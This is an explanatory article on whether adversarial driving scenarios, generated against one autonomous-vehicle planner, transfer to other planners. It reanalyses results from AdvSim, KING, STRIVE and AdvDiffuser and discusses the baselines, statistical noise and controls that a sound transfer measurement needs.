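# Whether adversarially generated driving scenarios transfer between planning algorithms

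## What is an adversarial driving scenario, and when does it transfer?

An adversarial driving scenario is a simulated traffic situation in which a search program has adjusted the behaviour of other road users until the car under test (the ego vehicle) fails, usually by crashing. Developers create scenarios like this because self-driving cars rarely meet dangerous situations on ordinary roads, so developers learn little from normal driving about how the software handles them.

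An adversarial driving scenario is produced by a search against one particular planner, the software that decides how the ego vehicle moves. It is a type of critical scenario, a term that Song, Hu and colleagues, in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, use for any traffic situation with an elevated risk of collision, loss of control or unsafe fallback, including bad weather, awkward road layouts and near misses. For example, a child who runs into the road after a ball creates a critical scenario for any approaching car.

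The source planner is the planner used in the search, and the target planner is a different one that a developer then runs on the finished scenario. The scenario transfers if it raises the target's failure rate above its baseline, which is how often the target fails on the same scenes unaltered. Because the search is slow and needs repeated access to the planner, scenarios that transferred well would help developers by letting them search once and test many planners.

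### What a planner does

*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides driving software into three modules. Perception turns sensor data into the locations of surrounding objects, planning finds a feasible path based on predictions of where those objects will go, and control converts the path into steering and speed commands. A typical planner takes in a map and the recent positions, headings and speeds of nearby vehicles, and outputs the ego vehicle's path for the next few seconds.

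A rule-based planner follows logic that engineers wrote by hand. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead, is more than twenty years old and still serves as a baseline. According to *nuPlan-R* (2025), PDM-Closed combines IDM with several candidate paths along the lane's centreline, simulates and scores each candidate, and selects the best.

An imitation-learned planner is a neural network trained on driving logs to reproduce what the human driver did next. PlanTF and PLUTO are examples. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) classifies UrbanDriver as imitation-learned, although UrbanDriver's training also uses a method from reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learned planner instead learns by trial and error in simulation, where a reward function scores its driving. *CarPlanner* (2025) presents one such planner.

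Diffusion-based planners also learn from driving logs, but they start with random noise and refine it step by step into a path. *RAPiD* (2026) explains why this helps. If the ego vehicle could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may choose a path between the two, which may be neither plausible nor safe, whereas a diffusion model can produce either manoeuvre.

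End-to-end planners go from sensor input to a path in one trained system. One example is TransFuser, which uses a front camera and a LiDAR (a laser scanner). TransFuser is also imitation-learned, because that label describes how a planner is trained, while "end-to-end" describes what it takes as input. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), which introduced Diffusion Planner, also tests a hybrid version that adds a refinement step after the learned model.

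### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the planner outputs a path and the tester checks it for collisions or compares it with what a human driver did, but the path doesn't affect what happens next in the scene. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle executes its plan, and the planner plans again from the resulting state. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) points out that errors then accumulate, since each action changes what the planner observes next. A learned planner can drift into situations that its training data never contained. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) gives this as the reason learned planners did poorly in closed loop on nuPlan, a large benchmark of recorded real-world driving.

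Open-loop and closed-loop tests can favour opposite planners. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that learned planners were good at forecasting the ego vehicle's recorded motion but bad at driving safely in closed loop, while rule-based planners were the reverse. Learned planners have improved since then. *CarPlanner* (2025) reports better results than the leading rule-based planners on nuPlan, though *RAD-LAD* (2026) still describes many learned planners as struggling to match the reliability of the rule-based PDM-Closed.

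Closed-loop results also depend on how the other vehicles behave, and the effect differs between planners. Researchers run nuPlan both with traffic that replays the recording and with traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. *Learning from Mistakes* reports that, on one test set, switching to reactive traffic lowers PLUTO's overall driving score from 89.90 to 78.62 and raises UrbanDriver's from 51.83 to 67.15. These scores cover more than collisions, and nobody designed the traffic to cause crashes. Still, the same change in traffic hurt one planner and helped the other, which is a reason to doubt in advance that adversarial scenarios will transfer fully.

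### How the search works

Methods differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Start from a recorded scene in which nothing goes wrong.
2. Choose a vehicle to alter. This vehicle is the adversary.
3. Describe its motion with a manageable set of numbers, such as a steering angle and an acceleration at each moment.
4. Run the planner in the altered scene and record where the ego vehicle goes.
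5. Score the outcome, for example by how close the two vehicles came, with penalties if the adversary leaves the road or hits a third vehicle.
6. Change the numbers so as to worsen the outcome for the ego vehicle, and return to step 4 until a crash occurs or the computing budget runs out.

As a formula, the search looks for

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \; J\big(\tau,\, e_{\pi}(\tau)\big)$$

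Here $\tau$ is the adversary's trajectory, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of trajectories the search permits. The planner is $\pi$, and $e_{\pi}(\tau)$ is the path the ego vehicle takes when $\pi$ drives it through a scene containing $\tau$. The failure score is $J$. Ding and colleagues give a general version of the same problem, in which the score also depends on the planner's policy.

The quantity that the search maximises therefore depends on the planner's response. Suppose a search against planner A produces a car that pulls out where A keeps its speed. Planner B slows slightly for the junction, and the car passes in front of it. The search made $J(\tau, e_{A}(\tau))$ large, but it never computed $J(\tau, e_{B}(\tau))$, and nothing in the procedure increases that value. Small differences in timing can be enough to change the outcome. At 10 metres per second, two planners that reach a junction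 half a second apart are 5 metres apart, which is about the length of a car.

### Two examples: STRIVE and KING

Rempe, Philion and colleagues presented STRIVE in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. They trained a neural network on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, to predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move. The network represents each vehicle's future as a short vector of numbers, and a decoder turns the vectors back into trajectories. STRIVE searches for changes to these vectors that cause a crash with the ego vehicle. Because the decoder learned from real driving, vectors close to those used in training produce plausible traffic, and a penalty keeps most vehicles' vectors in that range. The search chooses the adversary as it runs, by concentrating on whichever vehicle comes closest to the ego vehicle and relaxing the penalty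 for that one. Each scenario keeps two seconds of the recording and rewrites the next six. A second search then looks for a path that avoids the crash, and the researchers discard the scenario if there is no such path among the results.

Rempe and colleagues attacked two planners. Their rule-based planner, which re-planned five times a second but could not change lanes, crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the scenes altered by the search. The other, Replay, played back the recorded human path and so could not react. It crashed in 43.7% of the altered scenes. Replay collided much more often with cars that cut in front, because the rule-based planner could respond to them.

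*KING*, by Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, uses the driving simulator CARLA and no learned traffic model. Like the earlier method AdvSim, it adjusts each adversary's steering and acceleration at every time step. It converts these commands into positions with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations for how a vehicle moves when it steers and accelerates. The equations are differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any command would alter the distance to the ego vehicle.

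Each command affects that distance both by moving the adversary and by making the ego vehicle react to the adversary's new position. KING ignores this reaction when it calculates which way to adjust the commands. Against AIM-BEV, an imitation-learned planner that works from an overhead map of the scene, this shortcut produced collisions from 82.5% of the starting scenes, compared with 79.2% for the full calculation in the same computing time and 68.3% for the best method without gradients. Even with this shortcut, the scenarios still depend on the planner's reactions, because KING reruns the planner after every adjustment. Hanselmann and colleagues call the scenarios "adaptive to the specific ego agent".

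### Surrogate planners and the origin of the idea

Running the planner repeatedly is a problem if it is slow, belongs to another company, or doesn't allow gradients to be computed through it. A surrogate planner is a faster or more accessible substitute. STRIVE uses its traffic model as a surrogate. The model predicts the ego vehicle's path along with everyone else's, and the search takes its gradients from that prediction, which is continually adjusted to match the real planner. At the end of the search, the prediction was off by 1.23 metres for the rule-based planner. Rempe and colleagues found that a simpler method, which had no surrogate and estimated gradients in closed loop, was about 40 times slower and took several hours per scenario.

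STRIVE still runs the real planner throughout. A developer who cannot do that must build the scenario entirely on the surrogate and hope that it transfers to the real planner.

The idea that adversarial scenarios might transfer comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Szegedy and colleagues first examined in 2014 how examples made for one network also fool others. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, ran attacks across many pairs of surrogate and target models. They linked success to how sensitive the target is to small input changes, how closely the surrogate's gradients align with the target's, and how stable the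 surrogate's loss stays when its training data change. Transfer between classifiers is well documented but partial. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used a standard iterative attack to make examples against the network ResNet-50. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 (another convolutional network) 36.5% of the time, and ViT, which has a different architecture, 7.5% of the time. A simpler one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but VGG-16 54.6%, so a search that fits the source model more tightly can transfer worse. Transfer is harder to predict for a single example than on average. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a finding by Katzir and Elovici that nobody can reliably predict whether a given example will fool an unseen model.

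### What can be carried to another planner

An adversarial image reaches a second classifier unchanged, but in a closed-loop driving test, a second planner changes the scene as soon as it acts and may never reach the situation that defeated the source planner. Whether a scenario transfers can therefore depend on what the researcher carries over from the original test.

The simplest choice is a fixed trajectory. The researcher records the adversary's motion from the search against the source planner and replays it while the target planner drives, so the adversary does not react to what the target does.

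A reactive adversary is a program, usually trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses each move in response to what the ego vehicle is doing. The researcher trains it against the source planner, freezes it, and runs it against the target. Since it can adjust its timing, it might expose failures that a fixed trajectory would miss. Ding and colleagues are doubtful. In their example, the new ego vehicle takes a route that was absent from the adversary's training, and the scenario most likely poses no risk to it. They suggest that adversaries should learn a general plan, such as appearing suddenly from behind another vehicle, and leave the execution to a lower-level controller.

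The researcher can also reuse the generating method and rerun the whole search on the new planner, which produces new scenarios fitted to that planner. High crash rates on both planners then show that the method works on both, but not that scenarios transfer between them. The STRIVE results for Replay and the rule-based planner are of this kind, as are KING's for AIM-BEV and TransFuser, each of which collided in at least 80% of the scenes searched against it. Testing transfer requires running the new planner against a fixed trajectory or a frozen reactive adversary.

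The word "transferability" alone does not show which procedure a paper used. Ding and colleagues define it as generated samples applying to other algorithms, but they also ask that scenarios vary with the vehicle under test, which rerunning the search would achieve.

Hanselmann and colleagues ran one experiment with fixed trajectories, as part of a study on making a planner more robust. They held back a fifth of around 300 solvable scenarios in which AIM-BEV had crashed. They then trained the planner further on its original data, which contained only regular traffic, and replayed the held-back scenarios. The collision rate dropped from 100% to 57.14%, even though the retrained planner had the same architecture and had learned from none of the adversarial scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues had anticipated that a different overall driving style might be enough to avoid a crash in some scenarios,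 even if the planner was no better at avoiding collisions in general. Part of the drop also reflects selection, because the test set held only scenarios that had crashed the original planner.

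## How is transfer measured?

To measure transfer, a researcher generates a set of scenarios against each planner and then runs every planner on every set. The results form a table with source planners in rows and target planners in columns, and each cell holds the target's failure rate on the scenarios generated against the source. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same planner, measure the strength of a direct attack, and the other cells measure transfer.

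Comparing rates down a column is safer than comparing them along a row, because every rate in a column has the same target. A high rate in a row may only mean that that target crashes a lot in any traffic.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun et al., 2021) includes an early and unusually complete table of this kind, covering four driving systems with a baseline for each. The systems date from 2016 to 2020, so the collision rates are out of date, but the table is still useful for learning the method because it has nearly everything needed to work out how much of an attack transfers.

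### How AdvSim made its scenarios

AdvSim starts from UrbanScenarios, a collection of 5,000 recorded drives of 25 seconds each from several North American cities. Most of a drive offers little chance of a crash, so Wang, Pun and colleagues sampled many possible paths for the ego vehicle in each recording and kept the six-second stretch in which those paths hit other road users most often. This left 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation.

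In each scene, the program alters the path of one nearby vehicle. It can change the vehicle's starting position by up to 5 metres in each direction, its speed by up to 5 metres per second and its heading by up to 45 degrees. It can also vary the steering and acceleration over time. A kinematic bicycle model, like the one in KING, turns these values into a path. The program rejects paths that leave the road, hit another road user or collide with the human driver's recorded path.

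Because of that last rule, the human's path still avoids a crash in every altered scene. This matters for a transfer test because a scenario whose crash no braking or steering could have prevented would crash every target, and in a transfer table that would look like perfect transfer. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises generators that produce such scenarios.

The systems in AdvSim work from LiDAR data, so the program must also change the sensor data. It deletes the laser points from the vehicle's old position, fills in the background, adds the vehicle at its new position and removes any points that the vehicle would now hide. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the failure score depends on the altered path and uses it to pick the next path. The search is limited to 75 tries per scene. The failure score combines a collision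 cost with the distance between the system's plan and the human driver's path.

Wang, Pun and colleagues attacked four systems, all of them learned:

- IL is an imitation-learned network that predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly from LiDAR and map data.
- NMP (Neural Motion Planner) learns a map of how costly it would be to occupy each location, and plans with that map.
- PLT detects other road users, predicts their motion and then plans with a learned combination of interpretable safety costs. Its detection and prediction share a backbone network design with P3.
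- P3 (Perceive, Predict and Plan) predicts which parts of the scene will be occupied and treats those parts as costly.

In this open-loop test, each system receives one second of LiDAR data and plans the next five seconds, and the program checks whether that plan collides with anyone else's path. Every system gets the same input for a given scenario, so the results are directly comparable, but no system can revise its plan, even if it would have braked a second later.

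A recent result is another reason not to treat open-loop collision rates as measures of safety. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes retraining two camera-based planners on several sets of generated scenes. One set gave the planner DiffusionDrive its lowest open-loop collision rate on adversarial scenes, but the planner's closed-loop collision rate rose from 37.5% before retraining to 38.8% after.

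### Reading the table

These are the collision rates from *AdvSim*, in per cent, over the five-second plan. The first row gives each target's baseline on the unaltered scenes, and the figures in brackets are changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Source | Target: IL | Target: NMP | Target: PLT | Target: P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| IL | 25.2 (+4.8) | 17.1 (+2.6) | 9.5 (−2.6) | 6.8 (−1.7) |
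| NMP | 24.9 (+4.5) | 42.2 (+27.7) | 14.5 (+2.4) | 14.0 (+5.5) |
| PLT | 21.2 (+0.8) | 21.5 (+7.0) | 31.6 (+19.5) | 13.1 (+4.6) |
| P3 | 26.4 (+6.0) | 24.2 (+9.7) | 22.2 (+10.1) | 32.0 (+23.5) |

The direct attack does the most damage to three of the four planners, but IL crashes slightly more often on scenarios made against P3 than on those made against IL itself. Among transferred scenarios, those made against P3 do the most damage to every other planner, which Wang, Pun and colleagues link to P3 being the more robust system.

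Measured transfer is much smaller after subtracting the baseline crash rate. PLT crashes in 14.5% of the scenarios made against NMP, but it also crashes in 12.1% of the unaltered scenes, so the attack adds 2.4 percentage points. In scenarios made against IL, PLT and P3 both crash less often than they do in the unaltered scenes.

### The share of the effect retained

A single number can take both the baseline and the direct attack into account. Write $b_t$ for the target's baseline failure rate, $c_{s \to t}$ for its failure rate on scenarios made against the source, and $c_{t \to t}$ for its failure rate on scenarios made against itself. The share of the effect retained is

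$$R_{s \to t} = \frac{c_{s \to t} - b_t}{c_{t \to t} - b_t}$$

A share of 100% means the borrowed scenarios raise the target's failure rate as much as a direct attack does. Zero means they have no effect, and a negative share means the target fails less often than at baseline.

For scenarios made against P3 and run on PLT, the share is (22.2 − 12.1) / (31.6 − 12.1) = 10.1 / 19.5, or about 52%. The table below repeats the calculation for the other pairs. *AdvSim* reports the collision rates but not the shares, which are calculated here from those rates.

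| Source | Target: NMP | Target: PLT | Target: P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 9% | −13% | −7% |
| NMP | (direct attack) | 12% | 23% |
| PLT | 25% | (direct attack) | 20% |
| P3 | 35% | 52% | (direct attack) |

The median of the nine values is 20%. By this measure, a typical set of scenarios lost about four-fifths of its effect when used on another planner, though the best pair kept half.

IL is missing as a target because the ratio is meaningless for it. The direct attack on IL raises its collision rate by 4.8 points, from 20.4% to 25.2%, so the formula divides by a very small number. NMP's scenarios add 4.5 points and P3's add 6.0, and dividing these small increases by 4.8 gives shares of 94% and 125%, which look like complete transfer. If IL's collision rate under direct attack had been two points higher, P3's share would have been 88%.

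IL is also a poor choice of source because the search hardly made it crash more often, so there was little effect to transfer. The low shares in IL's row may reflect that weak attack more than how different IL is from the other systems.

Researchers who study image classifiers use a similar ratio without the baseline. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide the success rate of a transferred attack by that of a direct attack on the same target. Applied to AdvSim, their formula would give 70% for P3's scenarios on PLT and 30% for IL's, even though PLT crashed less often on IL's scenarios than on the unaltered scenes.

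They avoid this problem by testing only on inputs that every system handled correctly before the attack, which makes the baseline zero. A driving researcher could likewise keep only scenes in which no planner originally crashes. This test would count only new crashes, whereas subtracting the baseline gives a net figure, in which a new crash in one scene cancels out a crash that the alteration prevented in another. The two methods could give quite different results for planners that crash in 8% to 20% of the original scenes.

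The choice of failure measure can matter even more. A second transfer table in *AdvSim* gives the distance between each plan and the human driver's position after five seconds. For PLT, this distance is 5.10 metres on unaltered scenes, 7.32 metres on scenarios made against it and 5.23 metres on scenarios made against P3. The share retained is about 6% by this measure, compared with 52% for collisions. On the scenarios made against P3, PLT's plans barely moved on average but led to many more crashes, possibly because the altered vehicle often drove into the space where PLT was already going.

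### How much of this is noise?

The supplement to *AdvSim* states that its results refer to the validation scenes unless it says otherwise, and it makes no exception for the transfer table. With 409 scenes, a collision rate of 30% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{409}} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2.3 percentage points. The exact number of scenes may differ a little. A rate of 12.1% would mean 49.5 crashes in 409 scenes, and neither 49 nor 50 crashes rounds to 12.1%. One possible reason is that the program skips scenes in which no vehicle has at least 100 acceptable paths.

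An error of this size makes several of the entries inconclusive. The rise of 2.4 points for NMP's scenarios on PLT and the drop of 2.6 points for IL's are each about one standard error of the difference, so neither is good evidence that the scenarios affected PLT. The rise of 10.1 points for P3's scenarios on PLT is nearly four standard errors, which is strong evidence of some transfer. The 52% share is much less certain than the rise, because the direct attack and the baseline have errors too. Its rough 95% interval runs from about a quarter to about three-quarters.

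The targets drove through altered versions of the same scenes, but these estimates treat each collision rate as if it came from separate scenes. The true error is therefore probably smaller, though calculating it would require scene-by-scene results.

The paper also gives two figures for what appears to be the same direct attack on P3, 32.0% in the transfer table and 28.5% in a comparison of search methods, and does not explain the difference. Using the lower figure would raise the share for NMP's scenarios on P3 from 23% to 27.5%.

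### The controls a sound measurement needs

A convincing transfer experiment needs at least five things besides the transferred result:

- the target's baseline on the unaltered scenes
- a direct attack on the target, with the same search and the same budget
- an equally large change to the scenes that nobody optimised
- the same starting scenes for every source and target
- several random seeds, for the search and for the test runs.

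Baseline crash rates can differ a lot even among planners that look similar. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five planners on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Three were trained by reinforcement learning, with different penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The aggressive one crashed in 4.4% of scenes and the cautious one in 0.0%. If both then crashed in 5% of a set of transferred scenarios, the aggressive planner's crash rate would have risen by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 5 for the cautious one.

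A low transfer rate may mean that the target planner is safe or only that the scenarios suit a different planner, and attacking the target directly shows which. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise argues that an image classifier that survives a transferred attack may not be robust in general, because the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the classifier is to the model the attack was generated on.

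The same problem can arise when a developer retrains a planner and replays the old scenarios. In *AdvSim*, retraining P3 on adversarial scenes lowered its collision rate under attack from 32.0% to 17.7%. The paper describes generating the scenarios before the retraining, so this appears to be a transfer test from the old P3 to the new one. A fresh search against the retrained P3 might well find more crashes.

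The third control, and the easiest to forget, measures how often random changes cause failures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a large enough distortion makes all image classifiers less accurate, whether or not they share a weakness. In driving, the control would be to give the altered vehicle a random path from the permitted set and count the crashes. The closest test in *AdvSim* is a search optimised only for traffic-rule violations and uncomfortable driving. P3 crashed in 9.0% of those scenes, compared with its baseline of 8.5%, so moving a vehicle around does not seem to cause many crashes by itself. But that search may have favoured different or smaller changes, and the paper has no such result for the other three systems. The paper's "random search" cannot serve as this control because it keeps the random changes that raise the failure score.

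This control could also make transfer look stronger. Wang, Pun and colleagues picked scenes with dangerous interactions, and the program then moved one nearby vehicle without letting it collide with the human driver's path. For a planner that drives much like a human, a random change of this kind might make the scene safer than the original. If it lowered PLT's collision rate to 9.5%, for example, the optimisation against P3 would account for 12.7 percentage points of PLT's collisions, compared with 10.1 under the ordinary baseline.

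Wu and colleagues' method includes a version of this control. They first train a generator to insert an extra vehicle into a scene in a natural way, then tune the insertion so that the target planner crashes. Running another planner on scenes generated before and after tuning would separate the effect of the extra vehicle from the effect of the tuning.

The choice of starting scenes affects measured transfer because many recorded scenes have too little interaction for an adversary to exploit. Wu and colleagues found that the ego vehicle never moves in 20.44% of the Waymo recordings, and that 30.39% of starting frames have no other road user within 10 metres. If one source's scenarios came from busy junctions and another's from a random sample, the first would probably appear to transfer better regardless of the planners. AdvSim's rates are likewise not comparable with rates from an unfiltered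 dataset, because its scenes were chosen for their interactions.

Repeated runs are necessary because some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search can produce flaky tests. A candidate scenario that crashes the planner once by luck scores as highly in the search as one that would crash it every time.

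The planner can also introduce randomness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift-dispatching system whose dispatching algorithm made different decisions from run to run, even though the simulator was deterministic. A diffusion-based planner starts from random noise, so its decisions could also vary between runs unless the tester fixes the seed.

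Rerunning the source planner on its own finished scenarios gives a baseline for the target's crash rate. If the source crashes in only 80% of the scenarios that crashed it during the search, a target that crashes in 60% of them is much closer to the source than the 60% alone would suggest. Repeating the search with new seeds is a separate check, since Bayesian optimisation may find a different altered path each time.

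Even with all five controls, measured transfer depends on which planners are tested. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attack methods on 18 image models of four types and concluded that earlier work had often overestimated transfer, because most of it transferred attacks between convolutional networks. *AdvDiffuser* (2024), a paper on a later scenario generator, recommends including a rule-based planner as a target because its structure has little in common with that of the learned planners. AdvSim tests no rule-based planner, and its best-transferring pair, P3 and PLT, share a backbone design.

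### Selecting scenarios is different from optimising them

Some experiments select scenarios in which the source planner fails, instead of optimising scenarios against it. The researcher generates a pool of difficult scenarios without tailoring them to any planner, runs the source planner on all of them, and then runs the target planner on those in which the source failed. *Challenger* (2025) measures transfer between end-to-end planners this way.

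Selecting the scenarios that a source planner fails can produce a high transfer rate to a target planner even if the two have no particular weakness in common. For example, a pool of 1,000 scenarios might contain 100 hard ones and 900 easy ones. If each planner fails in half of the hard scenarios and 2% of the easy ones, and their failures are independent within each group, then each fails in 68 scenarios, or 6.8% of the pool. Of the 68 that the source fails, 50 are hard, and the target fails in about 25 of those. The target fails in about 37% of the selected scenarios, more than five times its rate on the whole pool, because most of the selected scenarios are hard for both planners.

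Optimisation fits each scenario to the source planner, so optimised scenarios could transfer worse than selected ones, even between the same two planners.

Selection and optimisation also need different baselines. When scenarios are selected from a pool, the natural baseline is the target planner's failure rate on the whole pool, since no scenario was altered in response to the source planner. When scenarios are optimised, the baseline is the target's failure rate on the original scenes, ideally alongside its failure rate on randomly altered versions of them.

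Many experiments combine the two by optimising first and then keeping only the scenarios that worked. Hanselmann and colleagues selected their held-back KING scenarios this way. The AdvSim table has no such filter. P3 crashed in only 32.0% of the scenarios made against it, but the transfer rates are calculated over all of them. PLT crashed in 22.2% of the same set, but the table doesn't show how many of those crashes were in scenarios where P3 had also crashed. PLT could therefore have crashed in anywhere from 0% to 69% of the scenarios that made P3 crash.

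## Do scenarios transfer between planners in closed-loop traffic simulation?

AdvSim's transfer table comes from an open-loop test, so no planner could react as the danger developed. Several researchers have run closed-loop tests in simulators that give the planner the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, so these tests exclude camera and lidar errors.

In these tests, scenarios made with one planner can cause extra crashes in another. It is harder to tell how much of the effect transfers, because only *AdvDiffuser*, of the experiments described here, compares transferred scenarios with a direct attack on the same target, and most of its effects are too small to distinguish from chance.

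### AdvDiffuser's traffic model and its guide

A search like AdvSim's has to start again for every new planner. AdvDiffuser instead uses a generator made of two neural networks, and only the smaller one has to change when the planner does.

The larger network is a diffusion model of ordinary traffic, trained on nuScenes recordings. It takes as input the map and the last two seconds of every vehicle's motion. Starting from random noise, it refines a short vector for each vehicle. A decoder then turns the vectors into steering and acceleration, and those into paths for the next six seconds.

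The smaller network is the guide. For any set of vectors, it estimates a future reward that rises when the ego vehicle collides and falls when the other vehicles hit each other or leave the road. At each refinement step, the program shifts the traffic model's proposal in the direction that raises this estimate:

$$z_{\text{next}} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \Sigma\,\nabla \hat{R}(\mu),\; \Sigma\big)$$

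Here $\mu$ is the mean that the traffic model outputs for the vectors, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the noise at that step, and $\hat{R}$ is the guide's estimate. The traffic model keeps the motion plausible and the guide pushes it towards a crash.

The guide first learns from recordings, without a planner. The researchers replay the motion of a randomly chosen recorded vehicle in place of the ego vehicle and surround it with generated traffic. The guide learns which traffic leads to collisions with a car that drives like that one. A second stage, called the warm-up, runs the generator against the planner under test and updates the guide from the results. The finished adversaries react to the planner as it drives, because the program can generate new motion more than ten times a second.

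### Transfer to a rule-based planner

The researchers compared AdvDiffuser with three other methods. AdvSim and STRIVE search for complete trajectories, while Adv-RL trains a reactive adversary by reinforcement learning. The most useful target for studying transfer is a simple rule-based planner that follows a lane graph. The researchers used each method to attack this planner directly. They also used each method to attack SimNet and TrafficSim, two neural traffic models serving as surrogate planners, and then ran the rule-based planner in the resulting scenarios.

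These are the rule-based planner's collision rates, in per cent. When the researchers replayed the recorded traffic unchanged, it crashed in 8.45% of scenes.

| Method | Direct attack | Source: SimNet | Source: TrafficSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim's method | 18.54 | 16.20 | 15.96 |
| STRIVE | 10.33 | 9.56 | 10.03 |
| Adv-RL | 10.56 | 10.74 | 9.62 |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03 | 11.03 | 11.50 |

The original table doesn't label which planner is the source and which is the target. According to the accompanying text, the rule-based planner had the lowest collision rates under attack, which supports this reading.

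The planner crashes in 8.45% of the replayed scenes even without an attack. AdvSim's method raises the crash rate to 18.54% when it attacks the planner directly and to 16.20% when the scenarios are transferred from SimNet. These are increases of 10.09 and 7.75 percentage points, so transfer loses about 23% of the effect. *AdvDiffuser* reports a loss of 13% because it compares the total crash rates. With TrafficSim as the source, it reports a loss of 14%, which becomes about 26% after subtracting the baseline.

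Even so, AdvSim's method kept about three-quarters of its effect here, compared with a median of about a fifth in AdvSim's own open-loop table. Closed-loop driving may not explain the difference, for two reasons. First, the search began from traffic generated by SimNet, whereas the baseline uses recorded traffic. Part of the rise in crashes may come from this change in traffic and would appear whichever planner the search attacked. If, for example, the rule-based planner crashed in 13% of SimNet's traffic before any optimisation, the direct attack would add 5.54 percentage points and the transferred scenarios 3.20, so the share retained would be 58%. Second, the search ran for only 20 rounds, and a short search may produce scenarios less specific to the planner it attacked than a long one would.

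### How many crashes lie behind the percentages

The test set probably has 426 scenes, because most of the collision rates in the paper correspond to a whole number of crashes out of 426. If so, the rule-based planner crashed 36 times in replayed traffic, 79 times when AdvSim's method attacked it directly, and 69 and 68 times when the method used the two substitutes.

With 426 scenes, a rate of about 10% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2 points. AdvSim's transferred scenarios add 7.75 and 7.51 points, more than three standard errors in each case, so they very probably transfer. The drop from 79 crashes to 69 or 68 could be due to chance, so it does not show that the scenarios lose any of their effect when transferred.

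For the other three methods, direct attacks add only 1.9 to 2.6 points, and transferred scenarios add 1.1 to 3.1. Dividing the transferred increase by the direct one gives retained shares of 55% to 118%, but these mean very little because both increases are so small. *AdvDiffuser* presents its method's stable results as an advantage, but they amount to 11 crashes above the baseline in the direct attack, and 11 and 13 after transfer.

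The paper's tables do not include the rule-based planner's collision rate when the traffic model runs without its guide, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 11 extra crashes the guide caused and how many came from replacing recorded vehicles with generated ones.

Crash counts also don't measure severity. In the direct attacks, the rule-based planner's collisions happened at an average of 4.72 metres per second with AdvSim's method and 7.26 with AdvDiffuser. The transfer table doesn't include speeds, so it wouldn't show whether a method that kept its collision rate on a new planner could be causing milder crashes.

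### Transfer to learned planners

The same experiment also used SimNet and TrafficSim as targets. The tables include no baselines or direct attacks for them, so a retained share can't be calculated, but sources can still be compared for the same target.

| Method | SimNet, source rule-based | SimNet, source TrafficSim | TrafficSim, source rule-based | TrafficSim, source SimNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
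| AdvSim's method | 20.89 | 33.33 | 20.89 | 31.69 |
| STRIVE | 18.54 | 19.48 | 16.43 | 15.49 |
| Adv-RL | 22.30 | 27.93 | 20.66 | 23.24 |
| AdvDiffuser | 19.01 | 17.37 | 17.14 | 15.49 |

With AdvSim's method, each learned planner's crash rate was 11 or 12 points higher on scenarios made with the other learned planner than on scenarios made with the rule-based one, a gap much larger than chance would explain. Adv-RL's results suggest the same pattern, but those of STRIVE and AdvDiffuser do not. STRIVE and AdvDiffuser both use a learned model to keep traffic close to normal, which may limit how closely the search can tailor scenarios to the planner they were made with. Their attacks may also have been too weak to show a difference.

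The researchers also tested AdvDiffuser's own traffic model, without the guide, as a planner. STRIVE and AdvDiffuser both caused the most collisions against this planner, whichever source planner they used. The researchers attribute this to an attacker predicting a planner's movements more accurately when the planner is built like the attacker's own model. If so, a transfer result depends on the generator as well as on the two planners.

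### Adapting an attack to a new planner

AdvDiffuser's warm-up makes its transfer figures hard to interpret. The paper reports that the collision rate rose against every new target within 90 warm-up steps, but it does not state whether the researchers warmed up the guide on each target before recording the rates in the transfer table. If they did, AdvDiffuser's 11.03% and 11.50% measure how well the attack adapts, and only the methods with no such step were tested for transfer. A clearer test would report the collision rate with the guide frozen after training on the source, and again after a stated number of runs with the target.

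Quick adaptation is still useful, because a developer who can run the new planner for a few dozen steps may not need scenarios that transfer without it. Its value then depends on how much access to the planner and computing time it takes compared with a fresh search.

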